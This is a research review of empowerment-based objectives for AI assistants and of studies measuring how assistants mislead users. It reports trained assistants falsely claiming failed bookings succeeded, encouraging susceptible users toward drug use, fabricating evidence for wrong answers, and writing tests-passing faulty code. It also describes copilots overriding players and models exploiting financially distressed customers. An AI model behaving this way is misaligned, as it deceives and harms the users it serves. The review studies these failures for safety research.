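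### Why the training could not reward belief steering

Ellis and colleagues used a fixed model to select which tokens to keep before training began. Fine-tuning adjusts the assistant to reduce the sum of −log P over those tokens. The sum does not depend on what a user thinks or does after reading a suggestion.

Suppose users make more varied choices when they wrongly believe a slow function is fast. An assistant trained by trial and error to maximize effective empowerment might then learn to describe slow functions as fast more often. Empower would neither reward nor punish the same false description, and would make it more likely only if the training programs contained something similar.

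People's reactions did have one small influence, in that Ellis and colleagues chose η = 4 for their human study after participants in a pilot tended to prefer it. That setting affects how much the assistant writes before stopping, and adjusting it is far too crude to teach the assistant how to change people's beliefs.

The assistant also had less to conceal than many assistants in the formal models, since only the user knew the question. It might still have known something about programming that the user didn't.

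This protection could disappear if a company repeatedly retrained an assistant on programs users had written with its help. The new training data would include the suggestions users accepted but not those they rejected. The assistant would probably predict its own earlier text well, so the procedure would keep much of it. Over several rounds, training could favour whatever users accept, including errors they don't notice, even though each round only trained the assistant to copy fixed text. Ellis and colleagues did not create such a loop, because they trained each assistant once, on programs written without it.

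### Plausible errors, and the measurements that would catch them

An assistant can produce by-product misinformation without any incentive to mislead, and the way Empower selects text probably affects which errors the assistant makes. Empower tends to end the selected text before an unusual mistake, because such a mistake has a low probability, but it can include a common one. If 95% of similar programs loop to *n*, the assistant learns to complete the loop that way, and may do so in the 5% that should stop earlier. Its remaining errors may therefore be mostly in ordinary-looking code, which users have the least reason to check.

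The published measures detect some of these errors but not others:

| What happens | Acceptance rate | Pass rate | Discounted pass rate | User's belief about the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user notices a bug and rejects it | Falls | No direct effect | Falls slightly, because of the reading | True |
| The user accepts a bug that the tests detect | Rises | Falls | Falls to 0 for that program | False |
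| The user accepts a bug that the tests miss | Rises | No effect | No penalty for the bug | False |
| The user rejects correct code as faulty | Falls | No direct effect | Falls slightly, because of the extra work | False |
| The user accepts working code with a false comment | Rises | No effect | No penalty for the comment | False, if they believe the comment |

Acceptance is the least useful of these measures for detecting misleading suggestions, since a convincing error raises it. Gemma, acting as the user, accepted 65% of suggestions from the original Llama model limited to ten tokens and 67% of those from Empower. Yet it solved only 6.4% of problems with the original model, compared with 17.6% with Empower. Ellis and colleagues told the simulated user that it could not change earlier code, so an accepted bug would usually remain in the program. Hidden bugs could explain much of the difference,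 in which case Empower reduced misleading suggestions. But suggestions could also be correct and unhelpful, and the user could make its own mistakes.

Before each decision, the simulated user had to write whether the suggestion continued the solution correctly or introduced a bug, which comes close to recording its beliefs. Comparing those judgements with the truth would show how often each assistant misled the user, with the original models as the control. Ellis and colleagues don't report this comparison. It would take some work, because a half-written program can't pass the tests even if the suggestion is correct. One method would be to have a strong programmer try to finish the program with and without the suggestion.

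The user was also a larger model than the assistant and was instructed to look for bugs in every suggestion. A person working with an assistant that programs better than they do would probably miss more bugs.

### Estimating empowerment from text

Empower uses predictability instead of measuring influence directly. EELMA, an estimator from Song and colleagues, is meant to measure influence from transcripts of what agents do. But it measures the language model's empowerment over its own environment, and scoring an assistant would require measuring the user's empowerment.

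Song and colleagues use a language model to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. They then apply to these lists the matching method that Myers and colleagues used in the block world.

The researchers checked EELMA's estimates in text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could calculate empowerment directly. The estimates ranked situations in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When the researchers reworded the descriptions, EELMA's typical errors were 0.05 bits in the gridworld and 0.13 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 bits for a method that counted each text as a separate state.

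EELMA was less reliable on realistic tasks. Song and colleagues applied it to four language models working on copies of websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with more empowerment tended to perform better, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Shopping sites showed no such relationship, perhaps because success depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right pages. Across all sites together, the correlation was only 0.39.

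The model Qwen2.5-32B did badly on tasks in a copy of Reddit but had a fairly high empowerment score. In 40% of its runs there, it left the copy for real external websites. It controlled where it went, so the score was not simply a measurement error, but that control was useless for the task.

Song and colleagues also warn that empowerment does not capture an agent's indirect influence over what other agents believe and do. An agent's score, high or low, would therefore not show whether it was manipulating someone.

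### What would change if the measure became a reward

To train an assistant on such a measure, a developer would have to estimate the user's influence and reward the assistant while it interacted with the user. The assistant's text would then affect both the user's behaviour and the score, which would remove the main protection that Empower provides.

Errors in the estimator would also matter more if an assistant were trained on its estimates. EELMA's estimate contains an error that varies with the situation and the action and, according to Song and colleagues, need not average out to zero. A modest error may do little harm if the estimate is used only to compare agents, but an assistant trained on it would learn to seek out situations where the error was large and positive. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage agents to game the measure, and they recommend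 using it alongside measures of task success and explicit safety checks.

Even a perfect estimate could reward suggestions that are hard to evaluate. In Ellis and colleagues' setting, one of the user's actions is to accept or reject a suggestion. If the two choices lead to different programs, the information carried by that decision equals its entropy:

| Suggestion | Chance that the user accepts | Information carried by the decision |
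|---|---|---|
| Clearly right | 95% | 0.29 bits |
| Clearly wrong | 5% | 0.29 bits |
| Hard to judge | 50% | 1 bit |

An assistant that received this score after every suggestion would do best by making suggestions that the user couldn't confidently judge. Some would be honest proposals about matters of taste, but others might be code too obscure to check. A score that also counted later steps could reverse this if good code gave the user more to do afterwards. These conclusions follow from the formula, and nobody appears to have trained a programming assistant this way.

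One obstacle is technical. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) rejects empowerment as a direct reward for language models because their training doesn't include the dynamics of an environment. This reason applies to models trained on fixed text, like Ellis and colleagues'. A model that uses tools or talks to simulated users has an environment, and EELMA shows that the model's influence there can be estimated, though imperfectly.

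Researchers have also used empowerment as a reward in complicated settings outside language models. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to increase their own empowerment in simulated robotics and in Crafter, a survival game. The Crafter agents learned to build houses at night when enemies appeared. The researchers scored these agents' empowerment using only what they were carrying. If the score had also included health, an agent could have raised it by learning to lower its own health on purpose.

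A developer training a programming assistant would also have to choose what counts as an outcome. If the developer counted only what the finished program does, and not the whole transcript, the assistant couldn't gain by varying its replies, but the program still might not do what the user wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore propose monitoring a deployed assistant by using its logs to measure how often users achieve the goals they pursue and how often they would do so by chance. A programming assistant's developer could estimate the first rate from how often users' programs pass their tests.

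The closest work on language-model assistants rewards them for learning from the user. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained assistants to handle incomplete requests, such as booking a flight for "next week". After each reply from the user, their method compares the probability of the assistant's next action given that reply with what the probability would have been if the reply had said only "No information found." Suppose the assistant asks which day the user wants to fly, and the user says Tuesday. If this raises the probability of a search for Tuesday flights from 15% to 90%, the reward is log₂(0.9/0.15), or about 2.6 bits, treating the search as a single token.

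Kong and colleagues prove that, on average, this reward equals the mutual information between the feedback and the assistant's next action. When the feedback comes from the user, this is the user's effective empowerment over what the assistant does next, though they don't call it empowerment. They combined this reward with one for completing the task and trained the assistants with simulated users. On tests that included clarifying requests and collaborating on code, their method did 14% to 16% better than comparable reinforcement learning methods.

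An assistant could increase the information reward by asking users to make choices that don't matter. It might ask which of two databases to search when both contain the same flights, and then use whichever one the user named. The answer would change the assistant's next action, and the user would wrongly believe that the choice mattered. Kong and colleagues found that high rewards were concentrated on steps relevant to the task, which suggests that this was not common in their tests. The task reward should also discourage wasted questions, but it has the least effect when all of the assistant's attempts at a task do equally well or equally badly, which is when their method gives the information reward the most weight. They did not measure whether users' beliefs were true.

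How long the assistant and user work together could matter too. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser that can only send messages and is rewarded for approval in each round. The more the user relies on the adviser, the more its later messages affect what they do, so encouraging reliance can gain the adviser more approval later than it loses at first. In one example, the adviser's best strategy includes encouraging reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen.

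By contrast, a reward based on effective empowerment would give the assistant nothing for blind trust at the step where a user accepted every suggestion, because those decisions would contribute no information. The assistant might still gain if trust made the user's other choices more varied. As in Oberman's example, a short test might not reveal an incentive that took many rounds to benefit the assistant.

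## Studies with human participants

At least three research teams have given people an assistant or interface trained on an empowerment-like objective. Participants landed a simulated spacecraft in one study, steered a cursor with a distorted mouse in another, and wrote Python programs in the third. In each study, people either performed better with the trained system or preferred it, but none of the teams measured whether it left anyone with a false belief.

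### Landing a simulated spacecraft

Du and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot receives each command and can replace it with another if it rates the player's choice as bad enough. The copilot has data on the craft but not on the location of the flags, so it can infer where the player is heading only from their last 20 commands.

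The researchers compared two copilots. Both earned a reward for landing between the flags, and one also earned a small bonus based on the variance proxy. The study therefore tested empowerment only as an addition to an ordinary goal.

Each copilot first trained for 500 episodes with a simulated pilot that usually repeated its last action. Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then practised the game for 25 episodes and played 50 with each copilot, which kept training as they played. The researchers varied the order of the copilots and didn't tell participants how they differed. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot trained with the empowerment bonus and 17% with the one trained without it (p < 0.0001).

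Du and colleagues don't report how often people landed without a copilot. The ordinary copilot may also have been a weak comparison. In simulations, a pilot that chose the wrong action 30% of the time landed 8.5% of its flights with the ordinary copilot, compared with 11.6% alone and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot.

Participants also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The p-values below allow for the number of questions.

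| Statement | With the bonus | Without it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had enough control over the craft | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful commands | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.371 |
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.007 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. Participants leaned slightly towards agreeing that even the better copilot overrode useful commands. Their comments suggest that it kept the craft steadier but gave them less control over the side thrusters.

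The software had access to both the player's command and the action that replaced it. The researchers could therefore have compared how often participants thought the copilot had overridden them with how often it really had, but they report no such comparison.

### A copilot that won't land

When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which they acknowledge can prevent landing altogether. A peer reviewer had asked about this, pointing out that simulated flights starting close to the goal tend to end in the same place, which lowers the variance.

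Suppose landing is worth 100 points and a hovering craft has a variance of 50 at each of the 400 steps left in the game. With a weight of 0.001 on the variance, hovering earns 0.001 × 50 × 400 = 20 points, so the copilot should land. With a weight of 0.01, hovering earns 200 points, so the copilot should stay in the air. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and kept 0.001, which worked best. They could test the weights this way because they knew players wanted to land, but a designer who didn't know what users wanted couldn't do the same.

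A copilot that keeps the craft in the air when the player is trying to land it is overriding the player. The bonus doesn't discourage this, because it depends on where the craft could go, regardless of who is steering. A copilot that ignored the player could still earn the full bonus, even though the player's effective empowerment would be zero. Measuring the player's own influence would correct that part of the problem, but it might not remove the incentive to hover, because a craft that has landed can't go anywhere else.

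A copilot can override players without misleading them, since a player whose craft won't descend can see that something is wrong. Smaller corrections are harder to notice. A player might mistake the copilot's steering for their own skill, or blame themselves for its mistakes, and Du and colleagues don't describe any signal that told players when the copilot had stepped in. Another reviewer warned that an overly aggressive copilot could change how people behave and lead to manipulation. The same reviewer doubted that the copilots learned anything in 50 episodes with a person after 500 with a simulated pilot. If the reviewer was right, the copilots could not have learned how real people's beliefs affected their score.

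### An interface that changes while people learn it

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, trained interfaces that turn a person's commands into actions without knowing what the person wants to do. Their score has two parts:

I(state before; command) + I(command; state after | state before)

The second part is effective empowerment over one step. Reddy and colleagues point out that it is the same for a normal keyboard and one with scrambled keys, since each key still produces its own character. They added the first part to favour intuitive interfaces. This part is high when people's commands vary between situations but are predictable within each one, whereas a confused person presses keys more randomly.

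The two-door corridor shows how far this helps. Suppose the user wants each room equally often, and the state reveals which one they want.

| User | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Guessing | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Deceived | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |

Effective empowerment alone rewards keeping this user in doubt. Adding the first part cancels that reward, but the total still doesn't favour telling the truth, because in this case it equals the overall variety of the user's commands.

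In the main experiment, 12 people moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to a target. The interface rotated their mouse commands by some angle, so pushing the mouse up might send the cursor left. Each person tried five random angles for ten episodes each. In a separate phase, an algorithm chose up to 30 angles, again for ten episodes each, using the scores so far to pick the next one. After half an hour of training, people did much better than with the random angles, and the score correlated closely with how well they did (a rank correlation of 0.87).

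The algorithm tended to settle on an angle close to zero, which gives a normal mouse, or close to 180 degrees, which reverses every movement. The reversed mouse is a real version of the swapped doors, because every command reliably has the opposite of its usual effect. People could watch the cursor and correct for the reversal, so it didn't leave them deceived. One participant described imagining the opposite of what they would normally do, and found 90 degrees the hardest.

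The person and the interface adapted to each other. The angle stayed fixed within each set of ten episodes while the person got better at using it, and the algorithm then chose a new angle based on scores that reflected how well the person had adapted. Some of the improvement may have come from the angles becoming similar from one set to the next, which let people carry over what they had learned. Keeping one random angle for a whole session would have tested this. The angles clustered around 0 and 180 degrees, which suggests that the choice of angle mattered too.

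In the questionnaire, participants agreed much more strongly that the system improved over time when the algorithm chose the angles (5.83 against 3.33 out of 7). They also gave higher ratings for feeling in control (4.92 against 4.08) and for the system responding as they expected (4.75 against 4.17), but these differences were not significant.

Reddy and colleagues also asked participants to describe their strategy, which is the closest any of the three teams came to recording what people believed about the system. One person wrote that after 30 episodes they no longer noticed any distortion, and another that they sometimes couldn't tell what the interface was doing to their input. The researchers published these answers but didn't compare them with the true angles. Asking people to estimate the angle after each set would have measured false beliefs directly.

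In a further test, Reddy played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. After the interface had trained for 200 episodes, he could usually avoid crashing and occasionally land. The interface never learned to fire the left thruster without the main engine, so he adapted by alternating between firing those two together and firing the right thruster.

Reddy and colleagues also scored existing recordings of people using other interfaces. An earlier Lunar Lander copilot had prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. This reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the flight, because a crash would have ended the game. Players who did worse had higher scores when influence was measured one step ahead, while players who did better had higher scores when it was measured over the whole flight. Whether an override counts as empowering can therefore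 depend on how far ahead the designer measures influence, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that this choice requires knowing something about what the user wants.

### Eighteen programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower, an assistant trained to complete predictable code and then stop, against the same language model without that training, which was limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a player walking on a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual keys. They worked alone for up to 25 minutes, then continued on the same problem with each assistant for up to 15 minutes. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

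Afterwards, the 18 participants wrote notes and chose between the assistants on three questions. Fourteen (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015), and 17 said they had to delete less of its work. Eleven (61%) found its suggestions more relevant, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.24).

The p-value for enjoyment matches a one-sided test, which tests only whether people prefer Empower. A two-sided test gives 0.031. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer Empower runs from 52% to 94%, so the study supports a preference but provides little information about its size.

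The editor recorded typing and accepted suggestions. The rows marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published averages.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions accepted per person* | about 17 | about 21 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
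| Deletions relative to average length* | 22% | 16% |

Empower had the higher acceptance rate (p = 0.0002), but people accepted fewer of its suggestions in total because it made fewer. The p-value is close to what a test would give if it treated all 9,700 or so suggestions as independent. Only 18 people received them, and some probably accept suggestions more readily than others, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

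Deletions show what people thought of a suggestion after accepting it. On their project page, Ellis and colleagues explain that the untrained model's suggestions were often based on wrong assumptions about what the user intended, and that people deleted more text from them. But those suggestions were almost twice as long as Empower's, and relative to average length, people deleted a larger share of Empower's text. This comparison is rough, because the suggestions people accepted may have been longer or shorter than average.

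Deletions can reveal a mistaken suggestion only if the user notices the mistake. If one assistant makes ten obvious errors and another makes ten that nobody spots, users will delete fewer of the second assistant's suggestions. People also delete correct code, for instance when they accept a long suggestion but want only its first line.

Ellis and colleagues don't report whether participants' programs worked, although participants could run test cases and submitted their files at the end. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they thought their code was correct, or what the accepted code did. Checking the submitted programs for bugs from accepted suggestions would help, but it wouldn't show whether participants knew about the bugs.

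### Why approval can't rule out misleading behaviour

Users can rate an assistant highly after it has misled them, because they may not know they were misled. *Who's in Charge?* examined over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the assistant received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values on its advice, probably because many had come to regret it. The users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more accurate answer.

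How often users accept suggestions doesn't reliably measure usefulness either. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers worked faster with a larger version of the model CodeLlama than with a smaller one, but they accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's. The difference in acceptance was not significant.

Newer studies have measured what programmers understand, using assistants not trained to empower users. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users completed more of the task but did substantially worse on 12 questions about their own code. They reported weaker understanding but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. The students had 50 minutes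 to build the game, about the length of a session in Ellis and colleagues' study, so researchers can detect a loss of understanding in that time.

*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and Haque, 2025) found that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot improved students' performance but not their comprehension. Self-reports alone may not reveal such gaps. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help slowed participants' reactions on a test of mental workload by 11%, but the workload they reported didn't differ significantly.

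Someone who doesn't understand a piece of code hasn't necessarily been misled about it, since they may know that they don't understand. The design of *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) helps to separate the two. Participants rate their understanding of their solution from 1 to 5 and later take a comprehension test. A high rating followed by a poor result would suggest overconfidence. None of the three empowerment studies made a comparison like this, so they can't show whether people trusted the systems to the right degree.

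No later study appears to have filled this gap. *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction* (Kille, Panchea and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment with assistance designed to preserve the natural variation in how people push a powered wheelchair. Participants felt more in control with it than with conventional assistance. However, the method doesn't maximise empowerment, and people can feel in control without knowing what the machine is doing.

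### Small groups and short sessions

Even with the right questions, these studies would have been too small to rule out a fairly common problem. If Ellis and colleagues had checked all 18 participants' beliefs and found nobody misled, the true share of similar people misled could still have been as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. The limit would be 14% for the 20 people in the lander study and 22% for the 12 who used the distorted mouse.

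The sessions also gave participants little chance to form or keep false beliefs. Players could see within seconds where a craft or cursor had gone. The programmers had spent up to 25 minutes on the problem before an assistant suggested anything, so they were better able to spot a wrong suggestion than someone new to it. They then had at most 15 minutes with each assistant, which was little time to come to trust it enough to stop checking its suggestions.

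## Evidence from assistants trained on other objectives

Researchers have measured misleading behaviour in assistants trained on other objectives, mainly people's approval. The results show that experimenters can detect this behaviour, and under what conditions it appeared. Because none of these assistants were trained to empower users, we can't infer the effect of that objective from these results.

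### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, who rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training then made replies like the approved ones more likely. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all conversations at the start.

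In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it hadn't tried yet, or to talk the user out of the trip. This is belief steering, because the lie earned a better rating only if the user believed it. The researchers had planted the error, so they knew which statements were false. The assistant could gain only because the user didn't see everything it saw, as with the observation interference that Emmons and colleagues describe.

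In another setting, simulated users discussed temptations such as drug use with the assistant. Williams and colleagues made only some of these users susceptible, meaning that they gave a thumbs-up when the assistant encouraged them to give in. Background notes described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the assistant. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

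Behaviour this selective is easy to miss. Standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users. If 2% of people are susceptible, a study of 18 people, like Ellis and colleagues', would have about a 70% chance of including none of them.

Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful advice, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by bringing up the weather.

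All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose what would please them. The experiment therefore shows what training does when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would reward them. Simulated users can also behave quite differently from people. In *PRISM-X* (2026), human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, and simulated users were more so.

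Some recent models target vulnerable people without being trained to. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models hidden instructions to promote whichever of two options they wouldn't normally recommend. In one example, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model always recommended the refund until it was instructed to promote the voucher, and then it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

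Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money trouble in this way. Among the nine open models, the hidden goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it wasn't an issue. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. So if an assistant trained on empowerment misled vulnerable users, the cause might be the underlying model or its instructions.

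### People who approved wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested with human participants whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made an assistant's wrong answers more convincing. RLHF usually means training a reward model to predict people's judgements, then training the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

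In one task, the assistant answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on general preferences between chatbots and one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the other task, the assistant wrote a program. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

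Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer about the stories, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the assistant before or after training. The last two columns cover questions that both versions of the assistant got wrong.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
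|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The assistants' answers were rarely more correct after training, but the assistants invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain their own mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

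The programming result may not be belief steering in the strict sense, because the score depended only on two tests and not on anyone's beliefs. The assistant learned to write programs that passed easy tests, and these programs fooled people who relied on such tests. An assistant trained on any score that ignores hidden faults might similarly misinform people as a by-product.

The story results have a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, found that the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information for the assistant to work out the answer. The reward models weren't given the story, so they couldn't check arguments against it and could reward them for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues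 repeated the training, the assistant gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The researchers then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did this only for the reward model based on general preferences, and they didn't repeat the study with people. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't rerun that experiment.

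Wen and colleagues still found that people approved more wrong answers from the trained assistants. This result is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect, because a developer would normally give the assistant the text it had to answer questions about. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll also co-led the experiments with simulated thumbs-up ratings.

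The flaw suggests that training favours persuasion over truth when neither the assistant nor its evaluator can tell which answer is right, because training can then improve only how persuasive the answer is. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which RLHF increased deceptive claims more when the model lacked the relevant fact than when it knew the fact was unfavourable.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

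El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) provides the strongest later evidence that training a model on an audience's response can make it less truthful. Two small models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

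GPT-4o checked each message for truthfulness by comparing it with the product description, biography or article it was based on. The table gives the share of messages that misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Messages | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
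| Elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

False content became more common in ten of the twelve comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Among the sales comparisons, the largest increase was from about 9 misleading pitches to about 15, in a test set of 1,024 products.

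Misrepresentation and success did not always increase together. After training on winning pitches, Qwen's sales pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.08% of the time, so the extra misrepresentation brought almost no advantage. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The abstract makes success and misrepresentation seem more closely linked than they were by pairing a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation. The detailed results show that the gain in vote share was Llama's and the rise in disinformation was Qwen's.

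El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. Simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so they predicted people's preferences well in this case. The question was about buying, so the answers don't show whether anyone believed the false claims.

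*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study with people, supports the same conclusion. It covers 76,977 participants in the UK, 17 language models and 707 political issues. Training methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The timing of feedback also affects whether an assistant misleads its users. In *RLHS* (2025), training a shopping assistant on immediate ratings made users more satisfied but made its advice less useful to them. The assistant learned to claim falsely that products had features the user wanted, such as 8K resolution. It became more truthful when the ratings were based partly on a simulation of what happened after the purchase.

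Developers have run into similar problems with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production team that decided not to use models that predict user ratings as a direct training reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom rewarded an assistant for asking a clarifying question.

### What the experiments had in common

In all three training experiments, the assistant used language with listeners who could be fooled, and the researchers had their own record of the truth. Training rewarded either the listeners' responses or a proxy for them.

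| Experiment | What set the training score | Who could be fooled | How the researchers knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | Simulated users who couldn't see the booking fail | They had planted the error |
| Wen and colleagues | Predicted human judgements, or two easy tests | 45 people with limited time | Answer keys and full sets of tests |
| El and Zou | Simulated audiences' choices | Audiences who saw only the messages | The original descriptions, biographies and articles |

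These conditions don't guarantee misleading behaviour, as Llama's social media posts show. An empowerment objective also wouldn't necessarily reward the same lies. Suppose a user's flight booking has failed and, if told, they would choose one of two other flights, each equally often. Their choice would carry 1 bit of information about when they arrive. If they believe the booking succeeded, they go to the airport, and their choice carries no information. Effective empowerment would therefore be higher when the assistant tells the truth, whereas the thumbs-up ratings rewarded lying.

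Talking the user out of the trip, however, could raise effective empowerment as well as approval, because doubt could make the user's choices less predictable, as with the two doors. No experiment has tested either prediction.

None of the three training experiments tracked a listener's beliefs about particular facts during a conversation. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure that does. It takes the listener's total error about a set of facts after the conversation, subtracts the error before it, and divides by the number of messages the speaker sent. Suppose a house has no garage and a buyer at first thinks there is a 50% chance it has one. If one message from the seller raises this to 90%, the buyer's error grows from 0.5 to 0.9 and the score is 0.4. An honest message that instead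 lowers it from 50% to 10% scores −0.4.

Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were. Their ratings correlated more closely with this measure (0.79) than with four alternatives, including a count of false statements (0.61), which misses true statements that mislead. But the listeners in the conversations were language models, and another language model estimated their beliefs, so the measure has not been checked against what human listeners came to believe.

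The measure also works as a training signal. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a simulated house seller to keep the buyer's beliefs accurate. It misled buyers less, scoring 0.11 on a rescaled version of the measure, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-trained model. It also did worse at the sales task, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.53. Another seller, trained only to succeed at the task, misled buyers about as much as the original model did. But this seller didn't get any better at selling, so we can learn little from it about whether rewarding sales encourages deception.

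*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* studied people in the UK, the US and India as they talked with language models about public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured how often the models used manipulative tactics separately from how much participants' beliefs and decisions changed. Both measurements are needed because a model can use these tactics without changing people's beliefs or decisions.

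### Counting false beliefs in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of false beliefs in ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated how much the rest might distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

About 0.076% of conversations (1 in 1,300) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example because the assistant might confirm a delusion or supply invented information. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. In 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100), the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values.

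The assistant rarely invented falsehoods outright. More often, it agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, such as that relatives or government agencies were following them. The user then built on each confirmation, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. An evaluation that counted only falsehoods the assistant introduced would miss much of this.

The risk depended heavily on the topic. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development. However, the screening removed purely technical conversations, so the low figure for software isn't good evidence that programmers avoid false beliefs about their code.

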